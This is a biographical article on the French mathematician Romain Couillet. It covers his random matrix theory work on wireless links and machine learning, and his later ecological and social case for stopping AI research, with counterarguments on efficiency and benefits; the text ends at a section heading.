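# Romain Couillet: from random matrix theory to the case against AI

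## Career, collaborators and honours

Romain Couillet is a French applied mathematician and a full professor at Université Grenoble Alpes (UGA). He became known for his work in random matrix theory, the study of how the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries behave. An eigenvalue measures how strongly a matrix stretches space along one of its main directions, and the eigenvalues of very large random matrices often follow predictable patterns. Engineers use those patterns to calculate how much data a radio link with many antennas can carry. From about 2015, Couillet and his students used them to work out how well machine-learning methods perform on data with many variables.

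In 2021 he decided to leave this work, and he has since argued on ecological and social grounds for winding down AI research and much of digital technology. *Quand on relève la tête du « guidon connecté »* (2026), an episode of his essay series, describes a catastrophe already under way, which digital technology accelerates and which makes it necessary to give up that technology quickly. He won a national prize for the mathematics in the year he decided to leave, and his opposition to AI did not grow out of any setback in his field.

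### From mobile phones to a professorship

Couillet trained as a telecommunications engineer. He lists two master's degrees from 2007 on his own page, one in mobile communications from Eurecom and one in communication systems from Telecom ParisTech. From 2007 to 2010 he worked for the chip maker ST-Ericsson as an algorithm engineer on LTE-Advanced, an upgrade of the 4G mobile standard, while preparing his doctorate at Supélec, an engineering school near Paris.

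The job influenced Couillet's early work, and his publication list includes four patent applications, two of them with his supervisor. They concern mobile links, such as correcting the small frequency error between sender and receiver, or estimating how a signal has been distorted on its way through the air. One, with Sebastian Wagner, covers precoding, which shapes the signals of a transmitter with several antennas so that it can serve several users at once.

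His supervisor was Mérouane Debbah, whose own thesis, defended in 2002, was on random matrices in the design of wireless networks. According to Université Paris-Saclay's *Merouane Debbah* (2020), Debbah taught for four years at Eurecom, where he overlapped with Couillet, until Supélec asked him in 2007 to set up a research chair in flexible radio for the equipment maker Alcatel-Lucent. Debbah trained 30 doctoral students and 15 postdoctoral researchers between 2007 and 2014, and Couillet was one of the first. In November 2010 Couillet defended his thesis, *Application of random matrix theory to future wireless flexible networks*, whose title matches the theme of the chair.

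Supélec then hired him as an assistant professor in its telecommunications department. In 2011 Centrale-Supélec advertised a doctoral project on electricity networks with many producers, with Enrico Zio as director and Couillet as co-director. The project responded to the spread of renewable energy, which disrupts a grid built to carry power one way, from a few large plants to consumers. A year later Couillet, Debbah and two colleagues published a game-theoretic analysis of electric vehicles in such networks. This work treats energy as an optimisation problem and proposes more computation as the remedy, so it would be a stretch to read his later ecological turn into it.

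At the start of 2015 Supélec merged with École Centrale Paris to form CentraleSupélec, which is why Couillet's employer appears under two names. On 2 February he defended his habilitation, the French qualification to supervise doctorates, on statistical estimation that withstands outliers when the numbers of variables and samples are both large. The jury included Leonid Pastur, who co-discovered one of the founding laws of random matrix theory in the 1960s. Couillet became a full professor in January 2016.

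### The move to Grenoble

Couillet moved to Grenoble in stages, partly with AI funding. In April 2018 he took up GSTATS, a data science chair at UGA for analysing and improving machine-learning methods with large-dimensional statistics. In June 2019 he took up a second chair, LargeDATA, which combined random matrix theory with graph theory and statistical physics. It was based at MIAI, the Grenoble institute in the French government's network of AI institutes. He was therefore leading part of the state's effort to expand AI research two years before he turned against it.

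Couillet moved to a UGA professorship on "AI and society" in September 2021, according to a news item on his page. That date conflicts with the biography at the top of the same page, which gives his years at CentraleSupélec as 2010 to 2020. His profile in The Conversation, a news site where academics publish, also gives 2020.

His teaching may explain both dates. Couillet's *Courses* lists a course on optimisation at Phelma, one of Grenoble's engineering schools, from 2018 and one on scientific writing from 2019. Four more began in 2020: two at Ensimag, the city's school of applied mathematics and computer science, and two at UGA itself, on functional programming and on fairness in machine learning. A doctoral course in Grenoble is dated 2012, which fits nothing else in the list and may be an error. He also continued to teach the course on random matrices that he had given since 2014 in a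 master's programme at Cachan, near Paris.

By 2020 most of his students were in Grenoble, even if he had not yet formally changed post. The only outside record of the move is an awards programme from SEE (2021), the French society for electrical and electronic engineering. It lists him at UGA and its computer science laboratory, LIG, on 13 December 2021, which confirms the move but does not show which of the two years is correct. September 2021 is the more likely date for the formal change of post, because Couillet ties it to a particular professorship.

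At LIG he joined POLARIS, a team with links to the national digital research institute Inria. By his own account, he had lost his place in the team by early 2026 and was a "free electron" in the laboratory. He is also a visitor at GIPSA-lab, the Grenoble laboratory for signal processing and control.

Couillet's break with mathematics was gradual. The computer-science bibliography *Romain Couillet* lists at least 174 works from 2008 to 2025, with twenty entries for 2019, nine for 2021 and three a year from 2023 on. Several of the late technical papers complete earlier work. One from 2024, on the fluctuations of eigenvectors, takes up a 2019 conference paper, and one from 2025 has the same title as a manuscript he submitted in 2022. The other two entries for 2025 deal with ecological redirection and digital de-escalation, which means slowing or reversing the spread of digital technology.

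### Collaborators and students

Debbah was Couillet's main collaborator in the early years. They began publishing together in 2008, on multi-antenna links and on OFDM, the technique 4G uses to spread a signal over many narrow frequency bands. In 2011 they published a textbook, *Random Matrix Methods for Wireless Communications*, and in 2013 a survey that presented the approach to signal-processing engineers in general. Their last joint papers date from 2016.

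By then, Couillet and Debbah had taken different career paths. Debbah took charge of Huawei's mathematical and algorithmic laboratory in France in 2014 to develop research for 5G. When Université Paris-Saclay profiled him in September 2020, he was working on both 6G and AI and was about to open a second Paris centre for the company, with a planned staff of 30. He said it no longer made sense to him to separate applied from basic research. Couillet, his former student, has come to view such close ties between laboratories and industry more harshly.

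Jack Silverstein, a mathematician at North Carolina State University, sat on Couillet's thesis jury and connected him to the pure mathematics of random matrices. With Silverstein and Debbah, Couillet derived formulas for the capacity of links in which several multi-antenna users send at once. The three of them and Zhidong Bai also found a way to estimate the power of several transmitters from the eigenvalues of the received signal. Walid Hachem, also on the jury, worked with Couillet on detecting failures in sensor networks. A failing sensor can push a few eigenvalues away from the rest, and in a 2013 paper the two measured how far these eigenvalues fluctuate by chance.

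From about 2012, Couillet's focus moved from telephones to statistics, and his main collaborator was Frédéric Pascal. With Silverstein, they studied robust estimates of a covariance matrix, the table of how each pair of variables varies together. An estimate is robust if a few wild measurements cannot spoil it. Such estimates are useful in radar, because echoes from the sea or the ground produce wild measurements. Couillet and Matthew McKay, then at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, applied the same tools to finance, where an investor who wants the least risky portfolio needs a good covariance matrix of share prices but seldom has enough data to estimate one. McKay later sat on Couillet's habilitation jury.

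Couillet's doctoral students did most of the machine-learning work. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists only one of them, Zhenyu Liao, who graduated from Université Paris-Saclay in 2019, but there were several more. Liao and Couillet analysed support vector machines (a standard method for sorting data into classes) and simple neural networks, including how these networks change during training. They later worked with Michael Mahoney on double descent, a pattern in which a model's errors fall, rise and then fall again as the model grows.

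Xiaoyi Mai, Couillet's student from 2016 to 2019, worked on semi-supervised learning, in which only a few of the examples are labelled. She and Couillet showed that the usual graph-based methods behave counterintuitively when the data have many dimensions, and they proposed a fix. Cosme Louart, who defended his thesis in February 2023, built much of the theory on concentration of measure, the tendency of well-behaved functions of many random variables to stay close to their average. The results then no longer had to assume that data follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. Mohamed Seddik, who received his doctorate in 2020, applied concentration of measure to artificial images. He and Couillet argued that the features a deep network extracts from such images behave statistically like a mixture of Gaussian distributions.

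None of these three followed Couillet out of the field, though he now wants research in it to end. Mai did postdoctoral research in Los Angeles and Lille. Louart spent two years with the Chinese branch of the electricity company EDF and became an assistant professor of statistics in Shenzhen in 2023. Seddik worked at Huawei's mathematical laboratory in Paris, which Debbah had headed, and then at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

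### Honours

All four of his main prizes were for his work in mathematics. In April 2011 he received the first, for the best French thesis in signal, image and vision. Club EEA, an association of university teachers in electrical engineering, awards it jointly with GRETSI, the French signal-processing society, and GdR ISIS, a national research network in the same field. The Lille computer science laboratory CRIStAL (2019) called it the most prestigious French thesis prize in signal and image processing, though one of its own graduates had just won it. His doctoral student Mai received the same prize in 2020.

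Couillet received the Bronze Medal of the CNRS, France's national research organisation, in January 2013. According to CNRS, the medal recognises a first body of research that has established someone as a specialist, and encourages them to continue. He received it little more than two years after his doctorate, while EURECOM, where he had studied, said in its announcement that the medal is usually awarded five to ten years after.

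Later that year he was a runner-up for a young researcher award from the Communications Society of the IEEE, the international engineers' association. The society gives one main award each year for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, open to members up to the age of 35 and judged on their publications and conference work over the previous three years. The main prize is 500 dollars, and two runners-up receive certificates worth 250 dollars each (IEEE ComSoc, 2012). In the list of winners kept by IEEE ComSoc, Giuseppe Durisi has the main award for Couillet's year, while Couillet and Kamel Tourki are listed as "Outstanding Young Researchers", the title reserved for runners-up. Couillet uses the correct title in his biography, but readers who don't know the rules may mistake it for the top prize.

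The 2021 Glavieux prize is the most important of the four, and its timing is the strangest. SEE and the French section of the IEEE created it in 2008 and award it every two years. It is named after Alain Glavieux, who discovered turbo codes, a way of protecting messages against transmission errors, with Claude Berrou. Candidates must be under 40 and must have done the work in France. According to SEE's *Prix Glavieux-Brillouin* (2022), the work should be scientifically excellent and also stand out for a proven innovation, a practical application that has been achieved or is close, or a transfer to industry. Debbah won in 2011, and Jakob Hoydis, who wrote several papers with him and Couillet, won in 2019.

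Couillet learned of the prize in October 2021, a month after starting his post on AI and society. The official citation is for his contribution to "general problems in random matrix theory in signal processing and communications", but he describes it as a prize for random matrices in machine learning, the part of his work closest to what he would soon oppose. At the ceremony in December, SEE also awarded a medal to Debbah, then at Huawei, for his part in designing fifth-generation wireless networks.

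## The mathematics he is known for

Couillet's technical work deals with statistics in the large-dimensional regime, where the number of variables p and the number of samples n are both large and of comparable size. Textbook methods assume many samples for each variable, but a base station with a hundred antennas may collect only a few hundred readings before the radio channel changes, and a digital image has as many variables as pixels. In such cases, individually accurate estimates can be badly wrong when combined, but mathematicians can calculate the laws that the errors follow.

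### A worked example

If 100 independent variables each have variance 1, their true covariance matrix has ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so all its eigenvalues equal 1. A statistician who estimates the matrix from 400 samples gets entries close to these, with a typical error of about 0.05 off the diagonal. But there are almost 5,000 different off-diagonal entries, and their errors add up.

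Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out the result in 1967. If p and n grow together with a fixed ratio c = p/n, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix spread over the interval from (1 − √c)² to (1 + √c)². Here c is 1/4, so the interval runs from 0.25 to 2.25. An analyst who did not know the law might mistake pure noise in a direction with eigenvalue 2.2 for an important pattern. Extra data narrow this range only slowly. With 10,000 samples, the eigenvalues still range from 0.81 to 1.21.

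Adding one real signal, a direction in which the variance is 1 + ℓ instead of 1, produces a separate eigenvalue at (1 + ℓ)(1 + c/ℓ), but only if ℓ is greater than √c, which is 0.5 in this example. When ℓ is 1, this eigenvalue appears at 2.5, above the noise. When ℓ is 0.4, the largest eigenvalue stays at 2.25, and its eigenvector contains no information about the signal's direction.

Even the visible signal is distorted, since its eigenvalue appears as 2.5 when the true value is 2. A naive reading would put the signal's strength at 1.5, but setting the formula (1 + ℓ)(1 + c/ℓ) equal to 2.5 and solving for ℓ recovers the true strength of 1. In much of his work, Couillet similarly calculates how high dimension distorts a quantity, then corrects the distortion or designs methods that account for it.

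### Stieltjes transforms and deterministic equivalents

The main tool for deriving such formulas is the Stieltjes transform. For a matrix with eigenvalues λ₁ to λₚ, the transform m(z) is the average of 1/(λᵢ − z) over all the eigenvalues, where z is a complex number. It determines where the eigenvalues lie, and is easier to handle than the eigenvalues because it equals the average diagonal entry of an inverse matrix, and mathematicians can track how that inverse changes when they remove a single sample.

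In the pure-noise example, m(z) approaches a solution of the quadratic equation czm² − (1 − c − z)m + 1 = 0. The solution contains the square root of z² − 2(1 + c)z + (1 − c)². For c = 1/4, this expression is zero at 0.25 and 2.25 and negative between them, where the eigenvalues lie.

The Marchenko-Pastur law describes an infinitely large system, but engineers work with finite ones, such as a system with eight antennas and known correlations between them. Couillet and his co-authors derived deterministic equivalents for such systems. These are non-random formulas that use the system's actual dimensions and correlations, and their distance from the random quantity they approximate shrinks to zero as the system grows.

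### Wireless links

A MIMO link has several antennas at both the sending and the receiving end. Its capacity grows in proportion to the number of antennas on the side with fewer, if the signal is strong and the antennas receive unrelated versions of it. Antennas crowded into a phone receive similar signals, which lowers capacity. The channel also changes randomly over time, so engineers used to simulate thousands of channels and average the results.

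*A Deterministic Equivalent for the Analysis of Correlated MIMO Multiple Access Channels* (Couillet, Debbah and Silverstein, 2009; published in a journal in 2011) replaced simulation with a formula for the data rate achievable when several users transmit to one base station. Each user's channel is a random Gaussian matrix multiplied by two fixed matrices, one for the correlations at the phone and one for those at the base station. The achievable rate is an integral of a Stieltjes transform, and its deterministic equivalent requires only two unknown numbers per user. A simple iteration finds these numbers, and Couillet and his coauthors proved that it always converges.

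The formula also shows that each phone should transmit along the eigenvectors of its own correlation matrix, with more power in the strong directions and none in the weakest. An earlier method for a single user needed nested simulations to find this answer. The authors could not prove that their procedure for dividing up the power always converges, though it did in extensive simulations.

Couillet and colleagues compared the formula with averages over 10,000 simulated channels for two users, with antennas a tenth of a wavelength apart. It was already very close with two antennas on each side, and with eight they found a perfect match. The theorem guarantees much less accuracy than this, because they had to accept a slower proven rate of convergence to allow strong correlations. However, the test compares one model with another. The channel model assumes rich scattering and no direct line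 of sight, so it does not fit a phone in full view of the mast.

Couillet's 2011 textbook with Debbah sets out the theory first and then its uses in radio. *Free Deterministic Equivalents for the Analysis of MIMO Multiple Access Channel* (2016), which treats the same kind of channel, cites both the book and the paper.

Couillet and Debbah also worked on cognitive radios, which listen for frequencies that nobody is using and transmit there. Such a radio must decide whether its antennas are picking up a weak transmitter or only noise. As the worked example suggests, it can conclude that someone is transmitting if the largest eigenvalue of the received signals lies well above (1 + √c)². A transmitter weaker than √c does not show up in the eigenvalues unless the radio collects more samples. In 2010 the two published a Bayesian method for several sensors that search together for several transmitters.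 With Silverstein and Bai, they also developed an estimator of transmitter power that, like the correction above, works back from distorted eigenvalues to true ones.

### From antennas to data

Random matrix theory carried over easily to machine learning, because many machine learning methods also rely on the eigenvectors of large matrices. A kernel method starts from a table of similarities between every pair of data points, usually calculated as a decreasing function f of the distance between them. Spectral clustering then sorts the points into groups using the leading eigenvectors of this table or a rescaled version of it. The usual justification is that members of the same group lie close together.

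Couillet and Benaych-Georges (2015), in *Kernel spectral clustering of large dimensional data*, showed that this justification fails in high dimension. They assumed a Gaussian mixture, in which each group follows a bell curve around its own centre, with groups just far enough apart for clustering to be possible but not trivial. Under this assumption, the squared distance between two points, divided by the dimension p, approaches the same value τ for every pair, whether or not they belong to the same group.

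Suppose the 400 samples in the running example form two equal groups in 100 dimensions, with centres one unit from the origin on opposite sides. The squared distance divided by 100 is then about 2 for every pair. Being in different groups adds 0.04, while chance moves the figure up or down by about 0.28, so two members of the same group are often further apart than two members of different groups. A single distance gives almost no information about whether two samples share a group, but the eigenvectors combine the small differences across about 80,000 pairs.

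Since all the distances are close to τ, only the behaviour of f near τ matters. Couillet and Benaych-Georges proved that performance depends on the statistics of the data and on the value, slope and curvature of f at τ. Someone looking for the best kernel can therefore search over these three numbers instead of all possible functions. The function does not even have to decrease. If its slope at τ is zero, the method ignores differences between the groups' centres, but it can become very good at separating groups that differ only in how their variables vary together.

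The authors also tried their formulas on 192 images of handwritten zeros, ones and twos from MNIST, a standard test set. These images are clearly not Gaussian, yet the predicted averages and spreads of the eigenvector entries visibly matched the real ones.

Neural networks were harder because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input. In *A Random Matrix Approach to Neural Networks*, Louart, Liao and Couillet (2017) studied a network with one hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed. Only the output layer is trained, by a form of linear regression. They proved that the training error approaches a value given by a non-random formula as the numbers of neurons, variables and samples grow together. They also conjectured a formula for the error on new data, which matters more in practice.

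Both formulas matched simulations of a 512-neuron network classifying handwritten sevens and nines. Calculating the curves with the formulas was 100 to 500 times faster than simulating the network, so a user could choose settings such as the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) without repeated trials. Louart and colleagues also found cases in which a poor choice of settings makes learning impossible. When two groups differed only in their covariances, a network with weights drawn from a bell curve could partly separate them, while one with weights of plus or minus 1 failed completely.

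These results rest on models that real data may not resemble. Seddik, Louart and colleagues (2020), in *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data…*, partly addressed this problem for images from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn random noise into realistic pictures. A GAN starts from a Gaussian vector, which has the concentration of measure property on which Louart built his theory. The usual layers of a neural network preserve this property, so the generated images have it too, as do the features that a second network extracts from them. The paper then shows that the matrix of inner products for such data behaves like that of a Gaussian mixture with the same means and covariances. Many standard classifiers use only this matrix, so finer details of the images do not affect them.

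Each layer can stretch differences between its inputs, and the argument requires that the total stretching not grow with the size of the network. Designers of GANs often limit this stretching already, to keep training stable. There is no such proof for photographs, but Seddik and colleagues saw the same behaviour in simulations with real images from ImageNet, a large photo collection.

In 2022 Couillet and Liao brought this work together in a second textbook, *Random Matrix Methods for Machine Learning*. It covers kernel methods, support vector machines, semi-supervised learning, graphs and neural networks, and contrasts low-dimensional intuition with what happens in high dimensions.

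The theory is best established for shallow or random networks. Other mathematicians, including Pastur, have extended it to random networks with several layers. It is also linked to trained deep networks, because these behave like kernel methods when their layers are infinitely wide. But the language models of 2026 have layers of finite width and learn their internal features from data, and none of the theorems described here predicts how well such a model will perform.

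### Cutting the cost of computation

In 2021 Couillet published two papers that use random matrix theory to save computing resources. If a method's performance depends on only a few statistics of a huge matrix, much of the matrix may be unnecessary.

In *Two-way kernel matrix puncturing*, Couillet, Chatelain and Le Bihan (2021) deleted entries at random, both from the data and from the table of inner products between data points, and calculated how much this worsens spectral clustering. In their running example with two groups, the formulas give an error rate of about 22% with the full table, compared with 16% for someone who knew the two centres exactly. Deleting half of the table raises the error only to about 23%, and deleting nine-tenths raises it to 37%. Once less than about 8% of the table remains, the leading eigenvector contains no information about the groups.

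Cuts to the data and to the table are interchangeable when both are drastic. The quality of the eigenvector then depends on the square of the share of data kept, multiplied by the share of the table kept. In a test with 4,000 artificial points, keeping 20% of the data and the full table gave an eigenvector of the same quality as keeping all the data and 4% of the table, although the two matrices looked completely different.

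Couillet and his co-authors also sorted GAN-generated pictures of tabby cats and collies. The error rate was 0.4% when they kept everything and 1.1% when they kept 1% of the data entries and 20% of the table. In the paper's summary they call the performance virtually constant, which is fair in absolute terms, although the number of mistakes almost tripled.

Computers multiply matrices quickly because they fetch data from memory in orderly blocks, and random deletion breaks up those blocks. Couillet and colleagues reported that, in practice, the time spent fetching scattered data cancelled out the gain from fewer multiplications. They called for better software and presented the paper as theoretical groundwork, not a method ready for use. The theory also fails if the deletions leave the matrix too sparse.

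The other paper came closer to a usable method. In *Random matrices in service of ML footprint* (2021), Tiomoko Ali, Liao and Couillet studied random features, a technique that approximates a kernel by passing the data through a layer of random weights. They proved that, for Gaussian mixtures, the distribution of the weights does not matter in the limit, provided it has mean 0 and variance 1. The function applied afterwards matters only through a few averages. They could therefore replace the weights with scaled values of −1, 0 or 1, and choose a function whose outputs are also −1, 0 or 1, tuned to give the same averages. Computing the features then requires additions but no multiplications.

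This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that plus-or-minus-1 weights can make a network fail. The two papers make different assumptions about the data and the weights, so the choice of weights may not be harmless in general.

In experiments on sevens and nines from MNIST, Tiomoko Ali and colleagues set 90% of the weights to zero with virtually no loss of accuracy and a shorter running time. On a dataset with 418,000 training samples, their method matched or beat a rival low-precision method while using an eighth of the memory, and another standard approximation while using between a sixteenth and a thirty-second. They count one bit for each stored feature, against 32 at full precision, but a choice between three values takes about 1.6 bits, which would reduce the saving from 32-fold to about 20-fold.

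The authors wanted to make it possible to process massive data on desktop computers "instead of relying on energy consuming giant servers", and they ran their own experiments on a single machine with 64 gigabytes of memory. Huawei helped fund both papers and employed Tiomoko Ali. Couillet later concluded that this kind of efficiency was not enough, and he now lists both papers on his website, with his other technical work, under the heading "Former Publications".

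## His argument against AI and the replies to it

### The 2021 decision

Couillet has described his change of course in two ways. In an earlier profile in The Conversation, he said he decided in 2021 to devote himself to "redesigning research in applied mathematics and computer science" for a coming post-industrial era. On his own page, he says he decided "to stop working in applied mathematics". In both, he mentions low-tech (technology that needs little energy and material and that its users can repair) and an "ecology of dismantlement".

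He moved away from technical research gradually. For the 2022 GRETSI conference, he wrote a text called "Mon entrée en résilience" (My entry into resilience) and another on convivial signal processing, but he also co-authored six technical papers. Work he had begun earlier kept appearing until 2025.

He set out his first position with two Grenoble colleagues, Amblard and Trystram, while he still held the LargeDATA chair. *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle devenir un outil convivial?* asks whether AI could become a convivial tool or whether all research on it should stop immediately. They wrote that many AI researchers admit to cognitive dissonance, because their daily work has lost its meaning and makes the ecological crisis worse.

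### Can AI be a convivial tool?

Their argument starts from the carbon footprint of the digital sector, which was growing by 6 to 9% a year, while the world needed to cut emissions by 5 to 7% a year to keep warming below 2°C. If both rates held for ten years, the sector's share of world emissions would at least triple. But the target applies to the whole economy, so AI could still grow if other sectors cut their emissions more. The argument therefore also depends on what AI is worth.

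Training, the stage at which a model learns from data, took 1.3 million kilowatt-hours for the most advanced networks of 2020 and caused about 500 tonnes of CO2 emissions. Viseur's *Des fonctionnalités à coût maîtrisé ?* gives nearly the same figures for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and equates the electricity to what 120 American homes use in a year. The emissions depend heavily on location. Five hundred tonnes implies about 385 grams per kilowatt-hour, several times the figure for France's mostly nuclear supply, yet Couillet and his co-authors price the electricity at French rates.

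They make two mistakes, both of which understate their case. First, they compare the 500 tonnes with the life cycle of three SUVs, which would be 167 tonnes each. An SUV emitting 250 grams per kilometre would have to travel more than 600,000 kilometres to emit that much. Over 250,000 kilometres it would emit about 60 tonnes, so eight SUVs is a better comparison. Second, they report that the computation needed for training doubles every 3.4 months and call this growth of 200% a year, but at that rate it grows to between 11 and 12 times the original amount in a year.

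Finally, they cite an empirical finding that halving a network's error multiplies the computation needed for training by 2⁹, or 512. Halving it twice would multiply the computation by more than 260,000. They conclude that AI is approaching a limit, that its footprint is growing fast, that it has few uses, and that its net effect on the environment is strongly negative.

To decide what should survive, they turned to the social critic Ivan Illich, who published *La convivialité* in 1973. For Illich, a tool is convivial if it gives people more control over their surroundings without making them dependent on it or increasing inequality. A bicycle passes this test because it extends a person's range, almost anyone can repair it, and its owner can walk when it breaks down. A car fails because it helps some people while taking space and choices from others. The three authors add that society may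 accept a tool when energy is plentiful but have to reject it when energy is scarce, so the climate figures affect which tools pass the test.

Illich applied the same test to research. He thought specialists had gained a "radical monopoly" over knowledge that people once shared, and he objected to funding advanced surgery for a few at the expense of teaching everyone basic hygiene. Couillet, Trystram and Menissier (2022), in *The Submerged Part of the AI-Ceberg*, extended this idea to deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Engineers can use it without understanding how it works, and Couillet and colleagues argued that it had displaced most alternatives in project funding, conferences and job offers.

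The mathematician Alexandre Grothendieck was a closer precedent. He won the Fields Medal and later resigned from his institute because it took military money. In his January 1972 talk *Allons-nous continuer la recherche scientifique ?*, he asked hundreds of physicists and technicians at CERN, the European nuclear research centre, whether scientific research should continue at all. Couillet, Amblard and Trystram cite him for the view that research enslaves researchers to their tools and serves destructive ends.

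They did not go as far as he did, and wanted to keep already trained networks that could run on light hardware, along with the theory that had made communication and storage efficient. Their favourite example came from Tanzania, where a team led by the physician Valérie d'Acremont wanted to improve the diagnosis of sick children in places without doctors or electricity. The team collected local data, compared several learning algorithms and chose the easiest to explain. Neural networks did no better and were too hard to explain. The team then turned the result into a decision tree on paper, a series of questions that leads a health worker to a diagnosis.

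This tree passes Illich's test because its users need no computer and can follow every step. Couillet and his co-authors gave no accuracy figures for it, and one success does not show how many other problems can be solved this way. They proposed more research of this kind, using decision trees, support vector machines and logistic regression, which run on ordinary laptops and need little data. Couillet had spent years analysing some of these methods, so his first position would have allowed much of the research in his own field to continue.

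### From convivial tools to dismantlement

Couillet gave up this compromise in late 2022. The first instalment of his column in *Le Postillon*, a Grenoble newspaper, was titled "Une seule issue possible, tout arrêter" (Only one way out, stop everything). In 2023 he and G. Poissonnier wrote a GRETSI paper on why and how to dismantle digital technology, which means deliberately closing its infrastructure instead of making it greener. In *Lisez la thèse !*, his June 2026 defence of his doctoral student Achille Baucher, Couillet called for closing semiconductor factories and data centres and stopping AI. He said he wanted to protect miners in Congo, workers at the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, and children addicted to screens.

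By then he was writing more about social harm than about carbon. In *Le cancer de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), he discusses SPRING, an 8.3-million-euro project led by Inria in Grenoble to develop humanoid robots for elderly care. The project's report, as he quotes it, describes frustrating conversations, irrelevant answers and patients who preferred a human. Residents and staff also worried about being filmed. The researchers recommended improving the design and educating staff. Couillet concluded that nobody wanted the robots. The report supports his conclusion about these robots, but the failure of one prototype is weak evidence about later ones.

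He has seen other effects in his classroom. In *Le grand remplacement des profs* (2026), he describes a student who had typed only part of a function's name when an AI tool, installed without his consent, wrote the rest of the exercise. Couillet had built the course around students helping one another, but now they asked ChatGPT instead. Attendance fell from 20 to 5 in a week, and by late April two students were left. Attendance was optional and he had no comparison group, so other causes may have contributed. He does not blame the students. In an earlier column, *GPT dans l’amphi*, he mocks a course leader who refused to give students the answers to exercises but let them get them from ChatGPT.

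In *Aux IArmes citoyens !* (2025), he turns to the military. Grenoble makes microelectronics for weapons, and a colleague told him that researchers at a GIPSA-lab open day had proudly explained to children that a drone had flapping wings so that the enemy would not notice it. Couillet thinks computer scientists hide behind the idea that science is neutral while their work feeds an arms race.

In these columns, he fears the people in charge of AI, such as company directors who want profit, armies that want weapons and administrators who want to save on staff. He writes nothing in them about a machine that escapes human control.

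He calls "frugal AI", "fair machine learning" and "ethical algorithms" oxymorons. This is partly a criticism of his own earlier work, since he published resource-saving algorithms and taught a course on fairness. In *Les STIP-Tease indécents de l’INRIA*, he ridicules a winner of an Inria competition for innovative ideas, a phone app that models the user's home and offers low-tech tips on saving energy. One obvious tip is to close the shutters when the sun is on the windows.

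An unnamed doctoral student made the fuller case against ethical AI in Couillet's column slot in June 2024. *Pour une IA pas(t)éthique* describes a two-day course on the ethics of AI for doctoral students. The teacher said that ethics concerns the choice of a desirable world, then asserted that AI offers a real opportunity to improve the world. That settled the choice in advance, and the class discussed only how to make algorithms transparent, explainable and fair. Hers is a good objection to any ethics programme that leaves out the option of not building a system, but it doesn't show that fairness or transparency is worthless in systems that people do build.

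Couillet's academic papers from 2025 are more measured. Their first author is Valentin Girard, who wrote one of them as part of his doctoral research. In *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth*, Girard, Rio and Couillet (2025) argue that digital de-escalation requires less hardware and a collective detachment from digital technology. They describe how digital devices depend on mines, chip factories and global networks, and how societies then organise themselves around the devices. This creates a ratchet effect, in which each step makes it harder for individuals to go back. They recommend simplification from below, with methods that help people give up digital habits. In *A Protocol to Address Ecological Redirection for Digital Practices in Organizations*, Girard, Martin and colleagues (2025) take up the same problem for organisations. Ecological redirection is a field of research on what people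 are attached to and what they can give up.

### Efficiency against growth in use

Couillet's case is much weaker if AI's efficiency improves faster than its use grows. Viseur, who works at the University of Mons in Belgium, argues that early figures make poor forecasts because industries usually perfect a product first and then make it cheaper to produce. AI companies have strong reasons to do so, since chips are scarce and subscriptions barely cover costs. Google's GLaM model, which came 18 months after GPT-3, used a third as much energy. Ho and colleagues studied more than 400 language models and found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Viseur also cites the International Energy Agency's finding that data centres' energy consumption was growing only moderately in early 2025 despite a surge in traffic, with exceptions such as Ireland.

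Ho's result weakens the 2021 argument about a wall. At the rate Ho found, the computing needed for a given performance halves nine times in six years, enough to cancel the 512-fold increase in computing required to halve a network's error. The 512-fold rule applies only if methods stay the same, but they have improved.

But AI's total energy use also depends on demand. A halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold gain each year, so total computation falls only if demand grows more slowly than that. Viseur doubts that demand will grow so fast, and points to slowing growth in visits to ChatGPT. Yet his notes put its weekly users at about 100 million in 2023 and 300 million in late 2024. If the computation needed to answer a question fell at the rate Ho found for training, a tripling of users in about a year would cancel the gain. People also give AI harder tasks, which need larger models and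 long chains of reasoning, and generating an image takes about 61 times as much energy as generating text. If training really grew 11-fold or more a year, as the convivial AI paper implies, efficiency gains would still leave a fourfold increase.

Girard and colleagues cite annual growth of 9% in the digital sector's energy use and 8% in its emissions. These figures cover far more than AI, but they don't suggest that consumption is under control. Couillet is probably right that efficiency alone will not reduce it. But his 2021 figures were a poor guide to AI's energy use because they described a single training run, while 60 to 70% of that energy goes into using models after training. Emissions are also easier to cut than energy use, because companies can switch to low-carbon electricity, though switching would not address mining, water or waste. According to Girard and colleagues, the world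 produced 54 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2020 and recycled only 17% of it.

### Whether the benefits justify the cost

In 2021 Couillet, Amblard and Trystram could still describe AI as a set of narrow applications in vision, games and some language tasks. That is no longer true, as models now carry out long software tasks on their own. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and models have since proved conjectures that had long been open. A paper decision tree may replace a neural network in a rural clinic, but none of the methods Couillet recommended for use on a laptop could have achieved these results.

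The three authors also called the energy use of neural networks incommensurable with that of the brain. By their own figures, a brain uses between 0.4 and 1 kilowatt-hour a day, so training GPT-3 took as much energy as a few hundred brains use in twenty years. That is not an absurd amount of energy for a model that serves millions of people, although running the model uses additional energy.

Couillet has changed his mind about what AI can do. In 2026 he wrote that there was no point in learning a programming language when AI writes the code on its own, and that computer scientists were already losing their jobs to it. He contrasted this with a 2023 statement by Éric Gaussier, the director of Grenoble's AI research programme, that such tools were meant to help people, not to replace any profession. Couillet's objection no longer depends on AI being weak. Under Illich's test, a more capable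 tool can be worse, because people depend on it more and lose the ability to do without it.

The environmental benefits are harder to judge. In a 2023 report commissioned by Google's parent company Alphabet, Dannouni and colleagues estimated that AI has the potential to help cut world greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030. Alphabet has an interest in a high estimate. Couillet and his co-authors had already argued that environmental uses are by-products of systems built mainly for advertising, message filtering, commerce and surveillance, so the harm done by the whole industry should count against them. But by the same reasoning, they should also have counted all the industry's benefits, including those in medicine and science, and they did not try to.

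### Closure or control

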